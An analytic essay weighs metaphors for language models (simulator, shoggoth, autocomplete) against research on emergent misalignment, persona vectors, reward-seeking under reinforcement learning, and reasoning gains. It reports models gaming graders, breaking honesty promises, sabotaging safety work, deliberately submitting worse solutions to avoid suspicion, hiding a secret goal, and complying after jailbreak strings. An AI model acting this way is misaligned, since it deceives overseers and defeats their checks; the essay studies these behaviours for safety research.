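In *inoculation prompting*, developers train a model on bad behaviour without spreading it by adding a line to the training prompt that asks for the behaviour, so that the response no longer suggests bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They credit the method to Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025). But the experiment with requested insecure code had already shown the effect in February 2025, a year before the persona selection model, so inoculation prompting supports that model as an explanation rather than a prediction. The earlier experiment was a more informative test,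 because Betley and colleagues ran it to find out whether apparent intent mattered, and the misalignment could have persisted.

One of the *Nature* referees offered a less psychological reading of that experiment. A phrase such as "for a security class" may simply be a strong cue for harmless text, so the model need not infer anyone's motives. The two readings are hard to tell apart because both predict the same result. The referee's reading is also close to what janus meant by simulation, since a model that continues a text according to what probably produced it will treat such cues as evidence about the writer.

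In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported a group of related results that they called *weird generalization*. In one experiment, they trained a model to name bird species using only outdated names from an 1838 bird book. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. When asked, it gave the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, and it gave 38 as the number of US states. In another experiment, which Evans discussed with 80,000 Hours, they trained a model on 90 facts, such as Hitler's taste in music, that were individually harmless but together matched his biography. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

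The researchers already had the idea when they did these experiments, since Evans had explained emergent misalignment as a change of persona eight months earlier. But they presented the results as surprising and do not appear to have published a prediction first. The results could have gone against the idea. One defender of the persona selection model has pointed out that it would have been hard to claim support if the model had learned the old bird names but otherwise answered as if it were the present day.

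The bird experiment is weak evidence that models simulate characters. Old bird names mostly occur in old books, so a model that only continued the style and content of similar text would also start to write as if it were in the nineteenth century. The Hitler experiment is better evidence, because the facts seldom appear together except in accounts of Hitler, and the model went on to behave like him in other ways.

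The idea most clearly came before the evidence in the case of *stories about AIs*. AI safety writers had worried for years that fiction about treacherous machines would teach models to behave the same way. This follows from the simulator view if a model that identifies its character as an AI draws on the descriptions of AIs in its training data. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues had already shown that descriptions can shape behaviour. They trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers.

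Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this worry directly by adding descriptions of AIs to a model's original training text. Marks and colleagues report that the finished assistant behaved worse after training on more descriptions of badly behaved AIs, and better after training on more descriptions of well-behaved ones. The prediction could have failed, since post-training might have erased the difference. Unlike the other results, this one gave developers something they could act on before training a model. But it does not clearly favour the simulator metaphor over the simpler view that models tend to repeat what their training text contained about AIs.

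Another prediction of the simulator view failed at first and later partly succeeded. If fine-tuning works by giving a network evidence about a character, the same evidence in a prompt should have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues put examples of insecure code in the prompt and could not produce emergent misalignment. In July 2026, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can make models broadly misaligned. The early failure shows that prompts and fine-tuning are not interchangeable, and that a person who had forecast the prompt result in 2025 would have appeared wrong for a time.

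Evans describes a more realistic test, in which Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it developed other bad behaviour, and when the researchers used it on their own safety project, it tried to sabotage the work. OpenAI had earlier found that training on examples of cheating increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Someone who considered cheating a sign of bad character could have predicted that both models would behave worse, but not that the effect would be broader in Anthropic's experiment.

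Developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to deny having any, or to say that it cannot reveal them. Marks and colleagues also predict that the first method will make the assistant more likely to lie in general. Nobody appears to have tested this yet, but someone could do so by training two copies of a model identically except for this reply and comparing their honesty on unrelated subjects.

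### Personas inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character that the network can already simulate, researchers should find internal signs of that character, and the same signs should appear when the network processes text about similar characters. The alternative is that fine-tuning creates new mechanisms for bad behaviour.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, June 2025), OpenAI researchers studied misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Like the Anthropic researchers who studied rhyming couplets, they divided the network's activity into features, then looked for those that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The feature they called "toxic persona" had the strongest control over misalignment. Strengthening it made the model's answers more harmful, and suppressing it made them less so. In ordinary training text, the same feature responds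 to quotations from morally dubious characters.

That is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something the network had learned from human writing. Evans had publicly described the change as a shift in persona two months earlier, so the finding could have contradicted his explanation. But the other four features with the most influence were "sarcastic advice", two more kinds of sarcasm, and "what not to do", which responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. The character therefore seems more like someone giving terrible advice as a joke than a committed villain. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", and Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was often unclear how serious the misaligned models were.

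Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found similar directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the network's activity produced the trait. Prompts and training data could both move the network along the same vector, as expected if both provide evidence about a character. The vector for evil was made up of features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to examples of these things in the original training text.

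OpenAI also found that further training on a small number of good examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different subject. This would be expected if fine-tuning had changed which character the network selects and left its knowledge of the others intact. Insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of the training data to cause misalignment, but bad medical advice needed to make up only 25 per cent. The simulator view does not imply either number.

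Marks and colleagues acknowledge a bias in the evidence from features. Representations that a network learned from human text may be easier for people to recognise than new ones it developed in post-training. Researchers who look for recognisable features could therefore find personas and miss other changes.

### Mistakes no character would make

Assistants sometimes make mistakes that hardly any person would make. Some assistants that could solve advanced mathematics problems have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the r's in "strawberry". If an assistant is a knowledgeable, human-like character, these mistakes need an explanation.

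Marks and colleagues attribute the assistants' mistakes to the network's limited abilities. They give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right answer. The author might also be using the number for another purpose, such as a coded message. Only this last possibility would count against the persona selection model, and they think the first two are more likely explanations of the mistakes.

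That is reasonable for the letters in "strawberry". A model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters, so no character it plays can count the letters easily. The explanation is also testable, because it implies that such mistakes should become rarer as networks improve, whatever character they play. But if developers may attribute every human-like action to the character and every strange one to the network's limits, no behaviour can count against the persona selection model. To avoid this, they would need independent evidence that the network lacks the ability in question.

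In another of their examples, the network clearly has the ability. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that it does, told the user that this was incorrect, then immediately reversed itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had conflicting expectations of the Assistant. It expected the Assistant to be knowledgeable, but also to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare it to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. This could be right, but they devised the explanation for this case. It would gain support if someone used it to predict correctly which other questions produce the same reversal.

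Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. No one would become more helpful to criminals after reading a garbled string, so they conclude that the string disrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, as alcohol might disrupt an author's writing. Researchers find many of these strings by searching for text that makes the reply begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". Once a character has begun to comply, a network that simulates it should continue in the same way. The persona selection model explains well why the reply continues to comply, but it doesn't explain why a particular string works.

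In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected the model's predictions even when it was writing as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose the assistant's task. Heads meant an easy probability question, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the outcome, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent, and it favoured the Assistant's preferred task across many variations of the test. Limited ability cannot explain this result, because the base model, before Anthropic's post-training, usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

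## The masked shoggoth

Tetraspace drew a base model as a monster, and the same model after post-training as the monster holding up a smiley-face mask. People who share the drawing usually mean at least one of three things:

- The assistant's friendly manner is a thin layer over the base model.
- What lies beneath that layer is alien, in that it works quite unlike a human mind.
- What lies beneath has aims of its own.

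None of these claims implies the others. A thin layer of good manners could cover a human-like character or a network with no aims. A chess program chooses its moves in an inhuman way but has no mask. Tetraspace remarked that the creature thinks unlike a human but need not be evil, which supports the claim about alienness and leaves the one about aims open.

The claims also lead to different predictions. If the layer is thin, the assistant's good behaviour should be easy to disturb. If the network underneath is alien, its misbehaviour should look strange to people. If the network has aims of its own, it should pursue them whichever character it is writing.

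### How thin the mask is

Post-training has proved easy to weaken, which supports the claim that the layer is thin. But the mask metaphor suggests that post-training changes only the assistant character, and it also changes what a model writes when no assistant is speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that offered instructions for making a biological weapon. The text was not laid out as a conversation, so nothing in it called for the assistant character. Claude changed the subject every time. They report that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing extremely harmful content, even outside chats.

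Studies of the networks' internal activity suggest that post-training adds little. Minder and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that under 1 per cent of the features in a post-trained model were specific to it. Such features often relate to refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the network's activity that tracks how far the model is writing as an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity the other way, models seemed to stop identifying as assistants. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent similar human characters. "Thin" is therefore a better description of how much post-training adds than of how far its effects reach.

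Post-training may also change models more now than it did when Tetraspace drew the mask in 2022, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether such training mainly brings out abilities the base model already had. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their original training text, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch. They expect that much more post-training will make models less like their base models.

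### Villains, paperclips and a sum

Emergent misalignment let researchers see what a model does when its good behaviour fails. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o praised Nazis and recommended antifreeze in muffins. These are the ideas of a crude human villain. An alien mind would have no particular reason to admire Nazis, whereas the human writing from which a network learns its characters includes a great deal by and about people who do. This evidence supports the simulator view more than the claim that something alien lies underneath.

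Even an inhuman goal can come from human writing. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. Claude completed it with "making paperclips" and then planned how to keep the subject out of its answer. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and they think the network produced a secret that suited an AI character.

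They predict from such cases that dangerous behaviour in AI assistants will arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from unpredictable alien drives. Someone who thinks of the model as an alien creature behind a mask should expect the opposite, so future failures could be evidence for one view over the other.

People who discussed emergent misalignment online disagreed about how much it had settled. One commenter thought the cartoonish villainy was a reason to revise the old expectation that a misaligned AI would be complex and inscrutable. Another replied that this was only one way for training to go wrong, and that the lesson was how badly people predict the results of training. The second commenter also said they would have predicted this kind of thing five years earlier. Their examples of possible outcomes were a model that cares about its own reward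 signal, one that adopts a moral principle nobody understands, and one that tries to predict text in some ideal sense. None of these resembles a villain, and an expectation broad enough to cover both them and the villain gains little support from any one result.

The second commenter was right that the sample is narrow. Researchers chose insecure code and bad medical advice because people recognise them as wrong. Human wrongdoers produce both, so the network could fit the training data with a human character. Training that rewards behaviour with no human counterpart might produce stranger results.

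The best evidence for something alien behind the mask comes from Anthropic's study of arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added numbers by combining shortcuts, but it described its method as carrying the one. That description came from human writing, while the shortcuts developed without anyone teaching them, because they helped the network predict text. This is close to what the drawing shows, since the assistant gave a familiar account of an unfamiliar process.

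Still, a model need not be alien for its explanation to differ from its process. People also estimate sums, and they often cannot say accurately how they reached an answer. The study examined only one fairly small model on this task, and it concerned how a network calculates, whereas the villains and paperclips concern what a model says it wants. A network can calculate in an inhuman way and still express only human wishes, so anyone who calls it alien should specify whether they mean its calculations or its stated wishes.

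### Emergent misalignment as the monster unmasked

MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025) reprints an opinion piece that Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio published in The Wall Street Journal on 27 June. They spent twenty minutes and ten dollars fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure code, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about what future it preferred for various groups of people. The unmodified model always answered with goodwill. The fine-tuned model sometimes stayed helpful or declined to answer, but at other times its answers expressed a wish for the extermination of an ethnic group. Its answers were hostile to Jews nearly five times as often as to Black people.

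Berg and Rosenblatt explain this with the shoggoth metaphor. They say training on the whole internet produces an alien intelligence, post-training paints a friendly face on it, and a little fine-tuning removes the paint.

They also write that results like these had led some researchers to call language models shoggoths, but the drawing came more than two years before the first paper on emergent misalignment. Nobody appears to have used the drawing to predict the effect, so the shoggoth explanation was fitted to the result afterward.

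The metaphor also fits the control experiments poorly. If removing a model's restraint were enough to reveal a monster, the jailbroken copy of GPT-4o should have sounded like one, but it rarely did, at least on the main questions. The insecure-code model did sound like a monster, even though it still refused most harmful requests and so had kept much of its restraint.

The opinion piece also describes the creature in two ways, as an "alien intelligence" and as something that has absorbed "man's darkest tendencies" from its training text. The results better support the human origin. Berg and Rosenblatt mention OpenAI's discovery of a "misaligned persona", which in the drawing would be another mask rather than the face behind it.

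They dismiss OpenAI's remedy, further post-training, as makeup on a monster. The remedy did improve the behaviour that OpenAI measured. This doesn't rule out something bad underneath, but no improvement in behaviour could rule that out for someone who regards all good behaviour as makeup.

### Shoggoth, router or operating system

A network could imitate human characters and still have aims that none of those characters share. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether this is true of today's assistants, and are unsure which is right.

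On the *shoggoth view*, the network plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor who could have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. Unlike the actor, the shoggoth need not have a human psychology. Someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could therefore still fail to predict the product's behaviour, because the network could override the character, or could drop it in an extreme and unfamiliar situation.

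The *operating system view* is that the network has no aims and runs a simulation, with the Assistant like a person inside it. In a strict version of this view, the network remains a pure predictor of text after post-training. In a looser version, post-training can make small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but these don't amount to a new source of aims.

The *router view* lies between these. It holds that post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which character appears. Marks and colleagues draw this mechanism as a small shoggoth operating a carousel of masks. If a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged, for example, the network might learn to change characters until one holds the user's attention. The chatbot as a whole would then pursue engagement, although none of its characters had that goal.

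Deception could arise in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it could write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so the user would be misled even though no character had lied. Someone who checked only whether the character was being dishonest would miss this.

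A router, which selects the character the model writes as, would be more limited than a shoggoth. It would be crude compared with those characters, and its apparent goal would be easy to guess from the model's training. That goal might not carry over to unfamiliar situations, and the model would always be writing as some character.

A neural network can have aims that come from no human character. Networks that started with random parameters have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models may be different. A language model can already simulate people who pursue goals, and training tends to adapt existing abilities, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses. Developers also mostly reward assistants for behaviour that a helpful,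 knowledgeable person could show, so simulating such a person is an easy way to get the reward. Both reasons would be weaker if developers trained models on work that no human does, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

### What models write outside a chat

One way to look for aims behind the Assistant is to give a post-trained model text that doesn't involve the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model added a closing quotation mark and then several lines of technical settings from a Jupyter notebook, a file programmers use for code and notes, as if the request were a line in that file.

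Base models behave in much the same way. Marks and colleagues usually see no more sign of coherent goals in post-trained models outside chats than in base models, and they count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view. If only the mask restrained the shoggoth, its aims should be more likely to show in a text with no Assistant, but in such a text the model wrote file settings.

The coin-flip experiment is an exception, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the outcome that suited the Assistant even though it was writing as the user. Marks and colleagues repeated the test in 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks Claude prefers with each of five it tends to avoid. Each pair appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped, so a bias towards the word "heads" cannot explain the overall result.

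This rules out the strictest operating system view, since a pure text predictor should not give extra probability to a coin landing in the Assistant's favour, but it is compatible with the other views. Supporters of the shoggoth view can argue that the network has adopted the Assistant's preferences, while supporters of a less strict operating system view can argue that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that post-training taught the network to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way.

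In one later cartoon of the shoggoth, the mask influences the creature. Something similar can happen without any post-training. janus has described stories by base models in which a character declares that the contents of a magic book will affect the rest of the story, and then writes in it. The character's words become part of the text that the network continues, so they affect what follows whether or not the network wants anything.

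The coin-flip result poses a problem for the view that the creature has aims of its own, because the preference belonged to the Assistant. Evidence of separate aims would be a stable preference that the Assistant does not share, or that conflicts with what developers trained the Assistant to prefer.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning might produce such a preference. A model could learn to do what its developers intended, or it could learn to infer what its grader (the process that scores its attempts) rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

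In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared what they did. If a model ignores graders, its behaviour should not shift toward whatever it believes the grader rewards. They used fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

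They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
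|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late copy was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They showed that its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought a grader would reward honesty.

Tests with no moral content gave similar results. Højmark and colleagues taught models that graders and users preferred different coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, copies from later in training followed the grader's preference more often. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. They also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained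 to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Some models wrote openly about their graders. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a late copy of o3 for an odd number, but other text in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to ignore the user. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

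The o3 experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes. It is less clear whether the experiment shows an aim in the shoggoth's sense. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation rather than a general trait. Their measure also cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. The released o3 also had further training that these copies lacked.

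In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it casts little doubt on the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable problems is not enough by itself to produce reward-seeking that this method can detect.

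### Why a trait can spread without a reward for it

Nobody rewarded o3 for thinking about its grader, so the increase needs an explanation. One comes from natural selection. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the rest. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more common in proportion to their success, then

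change in share = Cov(trait, success) / average success

where the trait is 1 for attempts that involve the grader and 0 for the others, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two vary together. The share rises to about 1.2 per cent after one round, 49 per cent after 25 and 99 per cent after 50. The figures are invented, and the formula is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

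*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this reasoning on a simple table of possible actions, using a common reinforcement learning method. The reward depended only on each action's quality. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany high quality and rarer if they tended to accompany low quality, and the Price equation tracked both changes closely. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that it held across several training set-ups. These studies explain how reward-seeking could grow but do not establish that it must, because that depends on whether thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward.

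*Physics of RL*, a blog post that preceded the o3 study, used a mathematical model to predict when training would favor reasoning about the reward. It assumes that in each attempt at a task, a language model either reasons about the reward or uses a skill specific to the task, and that it can improve at both. Reasoning about the reward is useful in many kinds of task, so practice in one can help in others. If this reasoning starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, it eventually wins out over them as developers add more varied tasks. With enough variety, it can win out even if the language model is very unlikely to use it at first.

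The post warns against taking the details of its model seriously. For instance, the model assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help an attempt that also considers the reward, an assumption the post calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over between many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so a variety of tasks might simply favour general skills.

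The post's prediction about variety is a real forecast, because varied training could turn out to have no such effect. The o3 study compared earlier and later copies from one training run and did not vary the mix of tasks, so it does not test this prediction. The post's claim that reward-seeking exists was not a forecast, because the author had already seen models reason that way.

### Whether the drawing forecast this

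The drawing is compatible with reward-seeking but did not predict it. Tetraspace drew the base model as the monster and post-training as the mask. In o3, however, reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. So if reward-seeking counts as a monster, post-training helped to create it.

The drawing also doesn't show what the creature wants, so a model that ignored its graders would have fitted it equally well. Predicting reward-seeking requires the added assumption that training favours any habit that helps a model score well, and that assumption leads to the prediction without the drawing. Writers on AI safety had reasoned directly from training, and vigji traces the idea of models that care about whatever produces their reward to a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a 2023 paper by Joe Carlsmith.

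The simulator metaphor also fits the result. Human writing is full of students who write what the examiner wants and employees who do whatever meets their targets, so a network could be simulating one of them. To help separate the two explanations, an experiment could have a late copy of o3 write as several characters with different attitudes to authority. If the grader's influence depended strongly on the character, that would favour a learned persona. Similar influence across all the characters, including those who despise being graded, would be better evidence for an aim beneath the mask.

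## Reasoning gains and the limits each metaphor implied

The reinforcement learning that made o3 more attentive to its grader was meant to improve its reasoning, and models trained this way have become much better at mathematics and programming. People who called language models parrots or autocomplete had often said that such systems could not reason, so these gains test that claim.

### From worked examples to open problems

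In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight step-by-step solutions in the prompt, and the model then wrote out its steps before answering. Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9 per cent of the school word problems in the GSM8K test when the examples gave only answers, and 56.9 per cent when they showed the steps. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that even the examples were often unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same test from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent.

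Written steps help because a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it can't solve a problem that needs more calculation than that. Each step it writes becomes part of the text, so the network can use that step to compute the next one.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through problems step by step. It reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, while GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. In January 2025, DeepSeek isolated the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly by applying it directly to a base model, without fine-tuning the model first. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

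Models took a little longer to improve at written proofs. In March 2025, researchers gave leading public models the problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad, and all of them scored below 5 per cent. Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In July 2026, according to Agence France-Presse, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

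AI then began to settle famous open problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI wrote its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof while working with Claude, and he published it only as Lean code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

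The code was 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written checkers had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December, using a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reported that Lean accepted the central theorem.

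These proofs are much better evidence of reasoning than exam scores, which can partly reflect similar questions in a model's training data. No training text contained the proofs, and Lean rejects a step that merely sounds right. But Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof doesn't show what a model can do alone.

### How long a task models can finish

The nonprofit METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has a model attempt it several times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

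P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the person takes, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model runs, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

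In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

The numbers are less exact than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

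METR also set tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas METR had placed every model clearly below it a year earlier.

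### What users of the metaphors said models would not do

Few people who used the five metaphors made predictions that named a task and a date. Marcus, who had described GPT-3 as trying to autocomplete sentences, did so in May 2022, when he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably from a plain-language description. Another was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

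Both forecasts have three years to run, and the words "reliably" and "arbitrary" make them hard to disprove. But the mathematics forecast will probably turn out wrong, because AI systems now write Lean proofs of theorems that had no published proof to convert. Marcus offered the list as limits on AI in general, so a wrong forecast would count more against his judgement of the field than against the autocomplete metaphor.

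LeCun made a bolder claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object standing on it, because he thought no text explains this. GPT-3.5, a text-only model whose training data ended in 2021, before the podcast, answered such questions correctly. LeCun had assumed that a model can learn only what some text states explicitly, but stories and instructions reflect such facts without stating them. His compounding-error argument has also failed for formal proofs, because a system can use rejections from the Lean proof checker to find and repair its mistakes.

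People who use the parrot metaphor have made few forecasts about reasoning since GPT-3's arithmetic contradicted Bender and Koller's. Bender's explanation that testers mistake likely words for reasoning may apply to a fluent essay, but not to a Lean proof, which a program checks without interpreting its wording. People still have to check that the theorem is stated as they intended, but for that they only have to read a few lines out of millions.

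The results on open problems contradict Chiang's expectation of a superficial approximation, at least in mathematics and for models also trained with reinforcement learning. His metaphor does not cover that kind of training.

The shoggoth drawing is silent about reasoning altogether. A monster could be brilliant or stupid, and the mask would look the same.

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, early writers on prompting who later wrote the role-play paper with Shanahan, anticipated some of these gains. In February 2021, almost a year before Wei and colleagues, they argued that some problems are too hard for a model to solve within a single token but manageable if the prompt makes it work in steps. This was not purely a prediction, because GPT-3 users had already seen hints of it. The argument followed from how much a network can compute per token and did not depend on treating the model as a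 simulator of characters.

### A ceiling at the human level

No prominent user of the simulator metaphor seems to have tied the claim that a model of human writers could never surpass those writers to a specific date or task. Sutskever disputed the claim in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that a good enough predictor could predict what an unusually wise and capable person would do, even if no such person exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued the following month that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

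A chess experiment shows that a model trained only to imitate people can outplay them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the moves in games by players rated no higher than 1000, a beginner's level. It played at a rating of about 1500 when it consistently chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability.

A chess model can outplay the weak players it was trained on because they make different mistakes. Suppose that in one position 40 per cent of players find the best move and the other 60 per cent choose among a dozen bad ones. A model that picks moves at random in these proportions will find the best move 40 per cent of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move will find it every time. The gain disappears when most players make the same mistake, and a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not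 surpass them.

Averaging out errors cannot supply an idea that no one in the data had, so the explanation for the chess result does not account for the Riemann proof. The proof still shows that current systems are not limited to what human writers have achieved, because people had tried and failed to find one for 167 years. It is unknown whether text prediction alone could ever have produced the proof.

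### Three experiments that found limits

In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on these than on the original problems. Some of the drop was noise, since the score of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time typically varies by about √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, from one set of 100 questions to another.

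Mirzadeh and colleagues got a clearer result when they added irrelevant remarks to the problems. One remark was that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 for o1-preview. They suspected that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data.

The kiwi result showed a real weakness in 2024 models, although the study did not test how often people make the same mistake. The explanation that models copy reasoning steps fits later results poorly. Copied steps cannot produce a proof of an open problem unless "copying" includes combining known steps in new ways, which is also how mathematicians work.

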